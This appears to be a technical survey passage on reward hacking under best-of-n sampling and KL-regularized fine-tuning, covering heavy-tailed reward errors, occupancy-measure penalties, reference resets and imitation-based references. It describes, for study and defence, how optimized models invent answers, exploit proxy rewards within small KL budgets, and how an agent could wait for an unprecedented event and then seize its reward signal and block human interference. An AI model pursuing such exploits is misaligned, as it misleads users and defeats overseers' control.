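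Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, the true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore also fall from the start, or fall and then recover. They propose ways to stop near the peak, including choosing among the samples with probabilities that rise with their scores instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Finding the peak requires some measurements of true quality.

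The same pattern appears in experiments on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the reward model's scores stayed high. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports the same for three language models and concludes that engineers can't use the score alone to decide how many samples to draw.

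Huang and colleagues also proved a limit on every method that selects answers using an imperfect reward model. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on answers from the original model. Let C measure how much likelier the desired answers are under an ideal model than under the original one. For any selection method, there are cases where it falls short of the ideal by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²)

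With a C of 100 and an ε of 0.1, the shortfall is 0.25 on the reward scale. So a reward model can be accurate on typical answers but unreliable on the unusual ones engineers hope to find.

Huang and colleagues propose a method that penalizes moving too far from the original model, and prove that its performance doesn't deteriorate as n grows. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute part of their case against best-of-n sampling. They measure success by how often a judge prefers the chosen answer to one from the original model, and show that best-of-n is optimal by this measure if engineers choose n well. But they agree that too large an n leads to reward hacking, and their remedy also penalizes answers unlikely under the original model.

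*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) reduces reward hacking on maths and picture questions by combining several reward models and adjusting the original model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. Changing the temperature also changes the reference, so the ratio bound applies to the adjusted model. Raising the temperature can make a disaster more likely under that model than under the original.

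## KL-regularized fine-tuning: the model before optimization

Unlike best-of-n sampling, which only selects among a model's answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the model itself. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of its answers, and the developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy reward, because it only approximates what people want. To limit the damage from its errors, developers subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from the base policy, the model as it was before this last stage.

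### The objective and its optimum

Let π₀(x) be the probability that the base policy gives answer x to a prompt, π(x) the probability under the model in training, and r(x) the proxy reward. Training maximizes

E_π[r(x)] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

The coefficient β is the price of moving away, in units of reward per nat. This differs from a fixed budget, because the model may move any distance if the extra reward pays for it. The best policy is

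π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x) = β · ln(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β · ln Z

Substituting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*). The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only policy that maximizes the objective.

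Suppose a user asks why whales migrate and the model has three possible answers. The reward model gives too high a score to the third, which sounds authoritative but is made up.

| | Proxy reward | True reward | Base policy | β = 2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short correct answer | 1 | 1 | 60% | 45.6% | 1.8% |
| Detailed correct answer | 2 | 2 | 39% | 48.8% | 8.7% |
| Invented answer | 5 | 0 | 1% | 5.6% | 89.5% |
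| Average proxy reward | | | 1.43 | 1.71 | 4.67 |
| Average true reward | | | 1.38 | 1.43 | 0.19 |
| KL from the base policy (nats) | | | 0 | 0.08 | 3.83 |

With the larger β, the model improves slightly by both measures. With the smaller one, it invents an answer nine times out of ten.

If all proxy rewards lie within a range of width w, the optimum also satisfies a ratio bound, under which no answer is more than exp(w/β) times as likely as it was before optimization. In the example w is 4, so the bound is 7.4 when β is 2 and about 3,000 when β is 0.5. This protection depends on the reward having a limited range and on training reaching the optimum.

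### Fine-tuning as Bayesian updating

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the base policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. On this reading, maximizing the objective means finding the closest approximation to the posterior that the network can represent.

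Without the KL penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring answer, and researchers have seen models trained this way lose fluency and variety in translation, summarization and dialogue. Korbak and colleagues point out that the policy would concentrate on one answer even with a perfect reward. Even if one story is the best possible, we don't want a model that can write only that story. They conclude that staying close to a target distribution explains the method's success better than reward maximization does, since other methods that minimize a divergence work well and are not reinforcement learning.

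Their account also distinguishes between developers defining the wrong target and training failing to reach the right one. They concede that it doesn't yet explain some regularities, such as reward rising roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, and that it offers little help in choosing β.

For safety, the weak point of the Bayesian update is its assumption that a high score indicates a good answer. Halving β squares exp(r/β), which is like counting the same evidence twice. In the whale example, the invented answer's score is too high, so counting it more than once makes the model more likely to give that answer.

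### Two reasons for the penalty

Developers limit KL divergence for two reasons, and each calls for a different reference.

One purpose of the KL penalty is to keep training stable. Reinforcement learning algorithms use data generated by a recent version of the model to estimate which actions are better than average. If an update changes the model too much, those estimates no longer apply. The reference for this purpose is therefore the version that generated the data, and newer versions replace it as training proceeds.

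The other purpose of the KL penalty is to keep the model where the proxy reward can be trusted. The reward model learned from answers like those of the base policy and may be badly wrong about unusual ones. For this purpose, the reference should stay close to the answers the reward model learned from. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider this the main purpose of the penalty in RLHF, because the algorithm keeps collecting fresh data and its estimates are accurate, while the reward always contains some error.

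### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa and colleagues ask whether a KL penalty can serve this second purpose. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger under the base policy. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, as with financial returns. It is *light-tailed* if that probability falls at least exponentially fast, as with the normal distribution.

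"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any target reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget. For example, suppose the proxy reward's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. A policy could match the base policy except that it produces answers with errors above t with probability 10/t. Those answers have an average error of 1.5t, so for large t the average proxy reward rises by about 15. As t grows, this increase stays about the same, while the KL divergence from the base policy falls towards zero.

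| Error threshold t | Probability under the base policy | Probability under the new policy | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10^27 | 1 in 100 million | 15 | 0.0000004 |

The KL penalty is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which it has grown. As t increases, the probability shrinks in proportion to 1/t, while the logarithm grows slowly. If the new probability falls a little more slowly than 1/t, for instance as 1/t^0.8, the gain in reward grows without limit while the penalty still goes to zero.

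This policy almost always answers as the base policy would have, so if the true reward is light-tailed, its average is no higher than under the base policy. The optimum formula also fails here because Z is infinite for every β. The objective therefore has no maximum, however large the penalty.

When errors are light-tailed, extreme errors are so rare that making them common requires a large KL divergence from the original model. If the probability of an error above t is e^−t, raising the average proxy reward by 15 requires a divergence of at least 12 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward and the error are both light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the average true reward grow without limit.

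Independence is essential to that result. Suppose the true reward follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For ordinary answers, with true rewards between −1 and 1, the proxy has an error with a standard deviation of 2, and for all other answers it is exact. The error averages zero at every level of true reward. But very high scores come far more often from ordinary answers with large positive errors than from excellent answers, so selecting for ever higher scores never raises the average true reward above 1. The whale example breaks independence in a similar way, because the reward model makes its large error on a worthless answer.

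The same problem can arise when a system keeps only answers that score above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. As the threshold rises, heavy-tailed errors eventually bring the average true reward back to that of the base policy, but the average keeps rising if the errors are light-tailed and independent.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for Llama's own text, but Llama would produce it with a probability of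 about e^−1340. A policy that output it 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 in reward, and its KL divergence from Llama would be 13.35 nats.

These two models therefore don't seem to have the low-KL exploit that the theorem describes. The evidence is limited, because the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences and both models are small. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. In other experiments, true quality fell when models optimized against small reward models for too long. If the errors are light-tailed, this is probably because they depend on quality, and a KL penalty gives no general protection against that.

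The theorem shows that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, but training won't necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. Once the proxy reward is high, a model could raise it further by making rare exploits more extreme, and still meet the target by letting its ordinary answers decline towards the quality of the base policy. Capping the reward prevents unlimited gains but can introduce a new error. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

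### Doing worse than the base policy

So far "reward hacking" has meant that scores rise while quality falls. A precise definition has to exclude cases where the proxy was never reasonable, such as when a developer rewards a model for the exact opposite of what they want. It also needs a threshold for how bad the result must be.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines both proxy rewards and reward hacking relative to the base policy. A reward function counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

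In one simulation, self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true goal is to shorten commutes, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But a car trained only to raise average speed stops on the motorway ramp and stays there, so traffic on the main road flows freely while everyone behind the car waits forever. The proxy was reasonable for the behaviour its designers had in mind, but optimization led to behaviour they hadn't considered.

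The whale example also fits. The proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.61 over the base policy's answers. With a β of 0.5, optimization lowers the average true reward from 1.38 to 0.19, so it counts as hacking. With a β of 2, the average rises to 1.43, so it doesn't count as hacking, even though the model invents answers more than five times as often as the base policy.

A learned reward model usually qualifies as a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if its mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε.

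### Comparing visited states

The usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each situation, or *state*. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that it should compare how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there. This is the policy's *occupancy measure*:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E_π[ Σ γ^t · 1{state s and action a at step t} ]

The discount γ is slightly below 1 and makes later steps count a little less.

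The difference matters because small changes in actions accumulate. Suppose an agent starts in a good state and at each step has a 1% chance of moving to a bad state it can never leave. With a γ of 0.99, it spends about 50% of its discounted time in the bad state. Doubling the chance to 2% raises this to 66%, yet the KL divergence between the two policies' actions is only 0.004 nats per decision. If the chances are 0.1% and 0.2% and γ is 0.999, the shares of time are almost the same, but the KL divergence per decision is a tenth as large. Laidlaw and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that no penalty from a broad family of action comparisons can guarantee that a higher penalized score means at least as much true reward as the base policy earns.

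Their simulation of a diabetes patient shows the same effect. The proxy reward favors spending less on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

For a language model that gives one answer to one prompt, the two comparisons are the same. They are also the same for KL when each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. They differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because the responses these agents receive are partly random.

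### The chi-squared bound

Laidlaw and colleagues also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio between the two policies instead of its logarithm:

χ² = E_π[ μ_π(s, a) / μ_base(s, a) ] − 1

Limiting the average probability ratio restricts large increases in rare behaviour much more than limiting KL divergence does. If a disaster has a probability of one in a million under the original model, an average ratio limit of 100 allows that probability to rise to about 1%. A KL limit of ln 100 allows 38%, and a strict limit of 100 on every ratio allows only 0.01%.

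Let G_proxy and G_true be the changes in average proxy and true reward, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. For any policy that never does something the base policy never does,

G_true ≥ (1/ρ) · ( G_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) )

The proof uses the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. Under the base policy, this part has an average of zero and a variance of 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise this average by at most the standard deviation times √χ². Any further gain in the proxy must come from a gain in the true reward.

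In the whale example with a β of 2, G_proxy is 0.47 and χ² is 0.27. The bound guarantees that true reward rises by at least 0.045, and it actually rises by 0.052. With a β of 0.5, χ² is 79. The bound then allows true reward to fall by up to 1.40, and it actually falls by 1.19.

A developer who maximizes the right-hand side of the bound can always stay at the base policy, where its value is zero, so in theory this method never leads to hacking. But it may not lead to improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a better policy exists but the bound doesn't guarantee any gain.

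They tested the method, called ORPO, in the traffic and glucose environments and three others. One was a pandemic simulator whose proxy omits the political cost of restrictions. Another was a small world where a robot waters tomatoes but gets a bonus for standing in a sprinkler. In the third, they fine-tuned a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, using a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method.

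| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visited states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

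Without a penalty, every policy did far worse than its base policy. Comparing visited states helped most in the glucose and tomato environments. The choice between χ² and KL mattered less, and in the pandemic simulator a KL penalty on visited states alone did best, at −10.2. For the language model, the main advantage of χ² was reliability. With χ², a separate judge preferred the trained model's answers to the base policy's about 52% to 54% of the time in all five runs, while with KL, one run fell to 12%.

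These figures overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because the experimenters used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength. A developer who could measure the true reward that well would have less reason to use a proxy.

### Preparing for the worst true reward

Many different true rewards can have the same correlation with a given proxy. In April 2026, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, proposed training the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. An imaginary adversary picks the true reward after seeing the policy, subject only to the correlation ρ under the reference policy. Solving the adversary's problem exactly gives

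G_true ≥ ρ · G_proxy − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − G_proxy²)

The new term, G_proxy², accounts for the part of the policy's deviation that raised the proxy. In the whale example with β = 2, it increases the guaranteed rise from 0.045 to 0.052. This equals the actual rise, because the adversary has hardly any choice with only three answers.

In the traffic simulator, the worst-case reward rose from about −19,600 with ORPO to −268 with the new method, in units of the reference policy's standard deviation. On the actual true reward, the new method did better than ORPO in the pandemic and glucose environments and worse in the other three. One would expect such mixed results from a method that guards against possible true rewards, most of which are not the actual one.

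Liu and colleagues also found that ORPO had trained one of its networks too briefly. Both methods use this second network to estimate how much likelier each state is under the new policy than under the reference policy, by learning to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. With too little training, ORPO's traffic policy still reached states that the reference policy never visits, where the correlation provides no guarantee. ORPO is designed to prevent reward hacking but still led to it in their pandemic runs, scoring −12.8 against −12.0 for the reference policy. Training the second network for longer raised the score to −11.1.

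Both methods require a value for ρ, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true reward. An estimate from a sample can be far too high if the sample contains no rare disasters. Suppose the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward in ordinary operation, where the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, but omits a disaster that lowers the true reward by a million units and happens once in a million steps. A sample of 10,000 steps will almost certainly contain no disaster and give an estimate of about 0.9. The true correlation is about 0.001, because the disaster accounts for nearly all the variance in the true reward.

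### When the base policy is bad

The definition of hacking uses the base policy both to identify the behaviour for which the proxy is informative and to set the standard for acceptable results. The first role is descriptive and needs only data. The second is normative, and a policy that fills the first role well may not be a suitable standard.

If a hospital's existing system misses one serious illness in five, and a new system trained on a correlated proxy also misses one in five, no reward hacking has occurred. A new system that misses one in four may not count as hacking either if it handles routine cases fast enough to do better on average, because the definition compares averages. A system that does slightly worse than an excellent base policy has hacked its reward, even though patients may be in no danger.

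Laidlaw and colleagues chose base policies that were already sensible. The traffic policy imitates a standard model of human driving, and the glucose policy imitates a controller tuned by the simulator's designers. The pandemic policy imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments used. For the tomato task, they trained a policy on the true reward and then made 10% of its actions random. They prove that if the base policy is close to the best possible, a policy with a positive bound is at least as close. Applying this result requires separate evidence that the base policy is close to the best possible, because its correlation with the proxy doesn't show that.

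Staying close to a mediocre reference also limits how much good the system can do. In the pandemic simulator, training on the true reward raised the score by 9.6 over the base policy, while the best penalized method gained only 2.0. It would be safer to use the base policy to judge where the proxy is reliable and to set the standard for acceptable results separately.

### Dropping or resetting the reference

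Some recipes for training reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, have weakened or removed the link to the base policy. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the KL penalty. The rationale is that a model must move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning, so the penalty is unnecessary. *DAPO* also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that checks the final answer. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with this recipe scored 50 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 47 for an earlier DeepSeek recipe that used about twice as many training steps. The paper's step-by-step comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the penalty.

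NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained. As the model moves away from a fixed reference, the penalty starts to dominate the objective and learning slows. With these resets, a 1.5-billion-parameter model kept improving for more than 2,000 training steps.

Both choices allow stable training, because a recent reference is enough for that. *DAPO* still limits how far each update moves the model from the version that generated the data. But neither recipe keeps the model close to the one for which there was first reason to trust the reward. This is less worrying when a rule checks the answers than when a learned reward model scores them, though Moya and colleagues' work on faulty checkers shows that such rules can also accept wrong answers.

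If each round of training reaches its optimum before the reference resets, then by the optimum formula each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds, the policy is the same as after a single round with a penalty of β/k. In the whale example, four rounds with a β of 2 give the same policy that one round gave with a β of 0.5.

| Round | Probability of the invented answer | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the first model (nats) | Average true reward |
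|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 24.7% | 0.22 | 0.68 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 63.2% | 0.34 | 2.35 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 89.5% | 0.18 | 3.83 | 0.19 |

No round moves the model more than 0.34 nats from its current reference, and the four moves add up to 0.82 nats. But the final model is 3.83 nats from the first, because KL divergences over successive moves don't add up to the total divergence. Someone who looked only at the penalty would mistake the last round for a return to caution.

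The distance from the first model can't exceed 4.6 nats with three answers, the distance reached by always inventing, but this limit doesn't apply when there are many answers. Suppose the proxy reward has a normal distribution under the first model, with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 1. Each round then raises the average reward by 1 and moves the model 0.5 nats from the latest reference. After k rounds, the distance from the first model is k²/2 nats, which is 50 after ten rounds and 5,000 after a hundred. Developers who reset the reference can still track this distance by keeping a copy of the first model and comparing against it throughout training.

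## Imitated references: when the baseline is a model of a trusted person

Designers may want an agent to stay close to what certain trusted people would do, but nobody can write down a person's policy. Designers can only record what the people did and train a model, the imitator, to predict it. The imitator then serves as the reference. A pretrained language model is such an imitator because it predicts text that people wrote, and it is the usual starting point for the base policy in KL-regularized fine-tuning. The penalty therefore measures the agent's distance from the imitator rather than from the people the designers trust.

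### Why closeness doesn't chain

A system that is close to an imitator in KL divergence may not be close to the person being imitated, even if the imitator is. This is because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, which holds for distances on a map and says that the distance between two points is at most the sum of their distances to any third point. Cohen and colleagues show this with an example that has only two outcomes.

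Let τ be the trusted person's policy, β the imitator's and π the system's. Suppose a hospital manager would never delete the waiting list, the imitator deletes it 0.5% of the time, and the system behaves exactly like the imitator. Then

KL(π‖β) = 0

KL(τ‖β) = −ln 0.995 ≈ 0.005 nats

KL(π‖τ) = ∞

The third divergence is infinite because the system sometimes does something the manager never does. Lowering the 0.5% can bring the second divergence arbitrarily close to zero, but the third stays infinite. The system in this example is still under its budget, and a budget of 1 nat would let it delete the list 30% of the time.

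Training an imitator controls the divergence in the wrong direction for safety. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026), a robotics paper, describes the standard method, behavioural cloning, which minimizes KL(τ‖β). This amounts to making the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible under the model. Because the divergence is an average over the expert's actions, an action the expert never takes affects it only by using up probability that the model could have given to the actions the expert does take.

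For safety, the imitator must rarely do what the person would never do. A ratio bound of the imitator over the person would ensure this, and ratio bounds can be chained. If the imitator is at most 10 times as likely as the person to take any given action, and the system is at most 100 times as likely as the imitator, then the system is at most 1,000 times as likely as the person. But a finite record of the person's decisions can't establish such a bound for actions it doesn't contain. If a manager makes 10,000 decisions without deleting the list, Laplace's rule of succession, a classic estimate for someone with no prior opinion, still gives a probability of 1 in 10,002 that the manager will delete it next time.

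### A predictor that rules nothing out

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result about an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction that favours short computer programs. The imitator considers every program that assigns probabilities to the next action or observation. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^−n. After each step, the imitator multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Its prediction, ξ, is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. If trusted people took the actions so far, ξ predicts what they would do next. No computer can do this calculation exactly, but it is a standard model of very careful and open-minded reasoning.

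Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. Let U be the utility function the agent maximizes, such as the sum of its rewards, and let E be an event that has just happened for the first time. Let h be the history so far, and v any number below the highest expected utility that a policy could achieve from here, according to ξ's predictions of the environment. The theorem states that some policy π has an expected utility above v and satisfies

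KL(π‖ξ) < Δ bits, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) + d

The constant d is small and accounts for some routine code. One bit is about 0.69 nats. After a simple, unprecedented event, a near-optimal policy for the given reward lies within a small KL distance of the imitator. The formula does not include what the trusted people would do after such an event.

The argument has four steps:

1. *Near-optimal policies have short descriptions.* "Search until you find a policy that scores above v" is a short program, once it has U and a number that tells it when to stop. The policy it finds may be very elaborate.
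2. *Simple possibilities get substantial weight.* For every program that predicts the trusted people, there is another that makes the same predictions until E happens and afterwards predicts the actions of the near-optimal policy. It is at most Δ bits longer, so it starts with at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight.
3. *The record can't rule them out.* Until E happens, the two programs have made identical predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative weight. The altered programs together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total.
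4. *The optimizer can exploit this.* After E, the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it. Switching to that policy therefore costs less than Δ bits.

Suppose Δ is 20 bits, or 13.9 nats. Someone sampling from the imitator would see the near-optimal policy about once in a million tries, but an optimizing agent with a budget of 13.9 nats can adopt it. The agent can also copy the imitator until a suitable event occurs, which uses none of the budget, and then use the whole budget at once.

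Cohen and colleagues argue separately from the theorem that the near-optimal policy is harmful, because a capable agent could get the most reward by taking control of the reward signal and stopping people from interfering. If only dangerous policies score above v, then the best policy within a budget of Δ bits must be dangerous. The theorem doesn't establish any danger if a harmless policy could score as high.

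A stricter measure of difference wouldn't solve the problem, because step 4 establishes a ratio bound of 2^Δ as well as a KL bound. A quantilizer that uses such an imitator as its base distribution has the same weakness when q is 2^−Δ or smaller.

### More data and other distances

More training data makes the imitator more accurate in familiar situations, but in the theorem it helps only because simple events in the training record are no longer unprecedented. The agent then has to wait for a new event that takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in a person's last month of life with the simplest in their second month. They also mention self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

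They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses events of the form "step T has arrived". Some enormous numbers, such as 10^100, have very short descriptions, so there is always a simple event ahead. An agent that operates for a week won't reach step 10^100, but an ordinary step number T still takes only about log₂ T bits to write down, which is roughly 20 bits near step one million and 40 near step one trillion. On this estimate, multiplying the data by a million raises the safe budget by only about 14 nats.

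Total variation distance does obey the triangle inequality, but it is a worse choice, because even with a perfect reference the optimizer shifts as much probability as the limit allows to top-scoring actions. Suppose it took some lower-scoring action more often than the reference does. Moving a little of that extra probability to a top-scoring action would raise the expected score without increasing the total variation distance, since it would reduce one difference from the reference and increase another by at most as much. The original policy therefore wasn't the best one available. In the hospital, an optimizer with a limit of 0.01 would move one percentage point of probability from its lowest-scoring plan to deleting the list.

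### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The agent, whose base policy was Mixtral, played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral played the student. After each of the student's replies, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was, as scored by a separate sentiment model. Conversations ended at 256 tokens.

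The usual fixed penalty per token didn't work. Either the agent found a strategy rewarding enough to outweigh the penalty, or the penalty was so high that the agent learned nothing. The team therefore built a network that enforced a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation, depending on the run.

The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty message from the teacher tended to get an empty reply from the student, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, worth 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it on the first few silences. Mixtral then predicted more silence from the pattern of the conversation, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the new spacing, and the agent fell silent less consistently.

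The team had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. Each cell gives the share of comparisons the first policy won, followed by the share the second won.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against base | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

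When the team doubled the length of the conversations but kept the total divergence budget the same, the average divergence per token halved, but empty messages were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A low divergence per token therefore gives little reassurance, because the agent can diverge once to change the pattern and benefit for the rest of the conversation.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who writes things like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral learned to predict. This is a reasonable guess, but they couldn't measure the second distance.

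The experiment shows that an optimizer can steer an imitator into a simple pattern with little KL divergence from the imitator, and that the result can be much worse than the imitator's ordinary behaviour. It doesn't test the whole theorem. Silence is simple whether or not it is near-optimal, so the result isn't evidence that near-optimality makes policies simple. Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian predictor, and the agent didn't wait for an unprecedented event. The team also says that its model and training were too weak to produce the failure in full.

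### Taking the lowest plausible probability

Cohen and colleagues' proposed fix comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). A Bayesian imitator averages over its models of the person, so it gives an action some probability if any model with nonzero weight does. The paper's pessimistic imitator instead gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns it.

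To decide which models are plausible, it ranks them by their current weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the total weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose. Suppose three models of the hospital manager remain, with equal weights:

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
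| Hire surgeons | 70% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Operate at weekends | 30% | 50% | 35% | 38.3% | 30% |
| Delete the list | 0 | 0 | 5% | 1.7% | 0 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 80%. With the remaining 20%, the imitator asks the manager to choose.

Let ν be the pessimistic imitator, and suppose the person's true policy τ is one of the plausible models. At every step, ν gives each action at most the probability that τ gives it, because ν takes the minimum over a set that includes τ. Multiplying over the steps gives ν(x) ≤ τ(x) for every sequence of actions x, so

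ln( π(x)/ν(x) ) ≥ ln( π(x)/τ(x) )

Averaging both sides over the system's actions gives KL(π‖ν) ≥ KL(π‖τ), so a system within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the person. This doesn't require a triangle inequality. A ratio bound carries over in the same way. If the manager would never delete the list, ν assigns deletion zero probability, so the system cannot delete it under any finite budget.

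The altered programs in the novelty theorem are then much less dangerous, because they can lower the imitator's probabilities but never raise them. If they count as plausible after an unprecedented event, their disagreement with the other programs makes the imitator ask for help.

The proof depends on the true policy staying among the plausible models. If the designers initially give it weight w, it stays among them at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. For example, if w is 1 in 1,000 and α is 1 in 100,000, the probability is at least 99%. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) applies the same reasoning to theories of how the world works. If the true theory is among the plausible ones, the real probability of harm can't exceed the highest probability that any plausible theory assigns to it.

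### How often the imitator asks

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda studied an imitator that acts by itself, in a world that never resets, and learns from the person whenever it asks. They proved that it asks less and less often. If θ is the probability of asking at each step and |A| the number of possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

With ten actions and the values of w and α above, this is about 2.4 × 10²⁰, so the bound would allow the imitator to ask at every step for longer than any real system will run. The result shows that asking eventually becomes rare, but gives no useful estimate of when.

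They also proved that any event sufficiently unlikely under the person remains unlikely under the imitator. This needs its own proof because an action can now come from either the imitator or the person it asks, which can make the action up to 1 + θ times as likely as under the person alone. The bound is very loose. With the same values, over 1,000 steps, it falls below 100% only for events whose probability under the person is less than about e^−600,000,000.

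A small simulation went much better than these bounds suggest. The imitator learned to choose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, each of whom would leave if the choices clearly didn't match their tastes. It started with about half a million models of the travel agent, one of which was correct. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in roughly 12,000 recommendations, and no client left. At one point, its plausible models assigned one recommendation probabilities ranging from 11% to 44%, so it used the lowest, 11%.

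A real person is unlikely to match any model in the set exactly, and the proofs don't cover a set that contains only good approximations. Designers must also estimate w to choose α, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda have no general method for estimating w. The imitator may discard the true policy if α is too large, and it queries the person too often if α is too small.

### What the repair costs

The pessimistic imitator is intractable because it must compare a vast number of models at every step. A few separately trained networks might stand in for the plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant possibility. For example, three networks trained on similar text might all predict more silence after a few empty messages, so even the lowest probability they gave to silence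 would be high.

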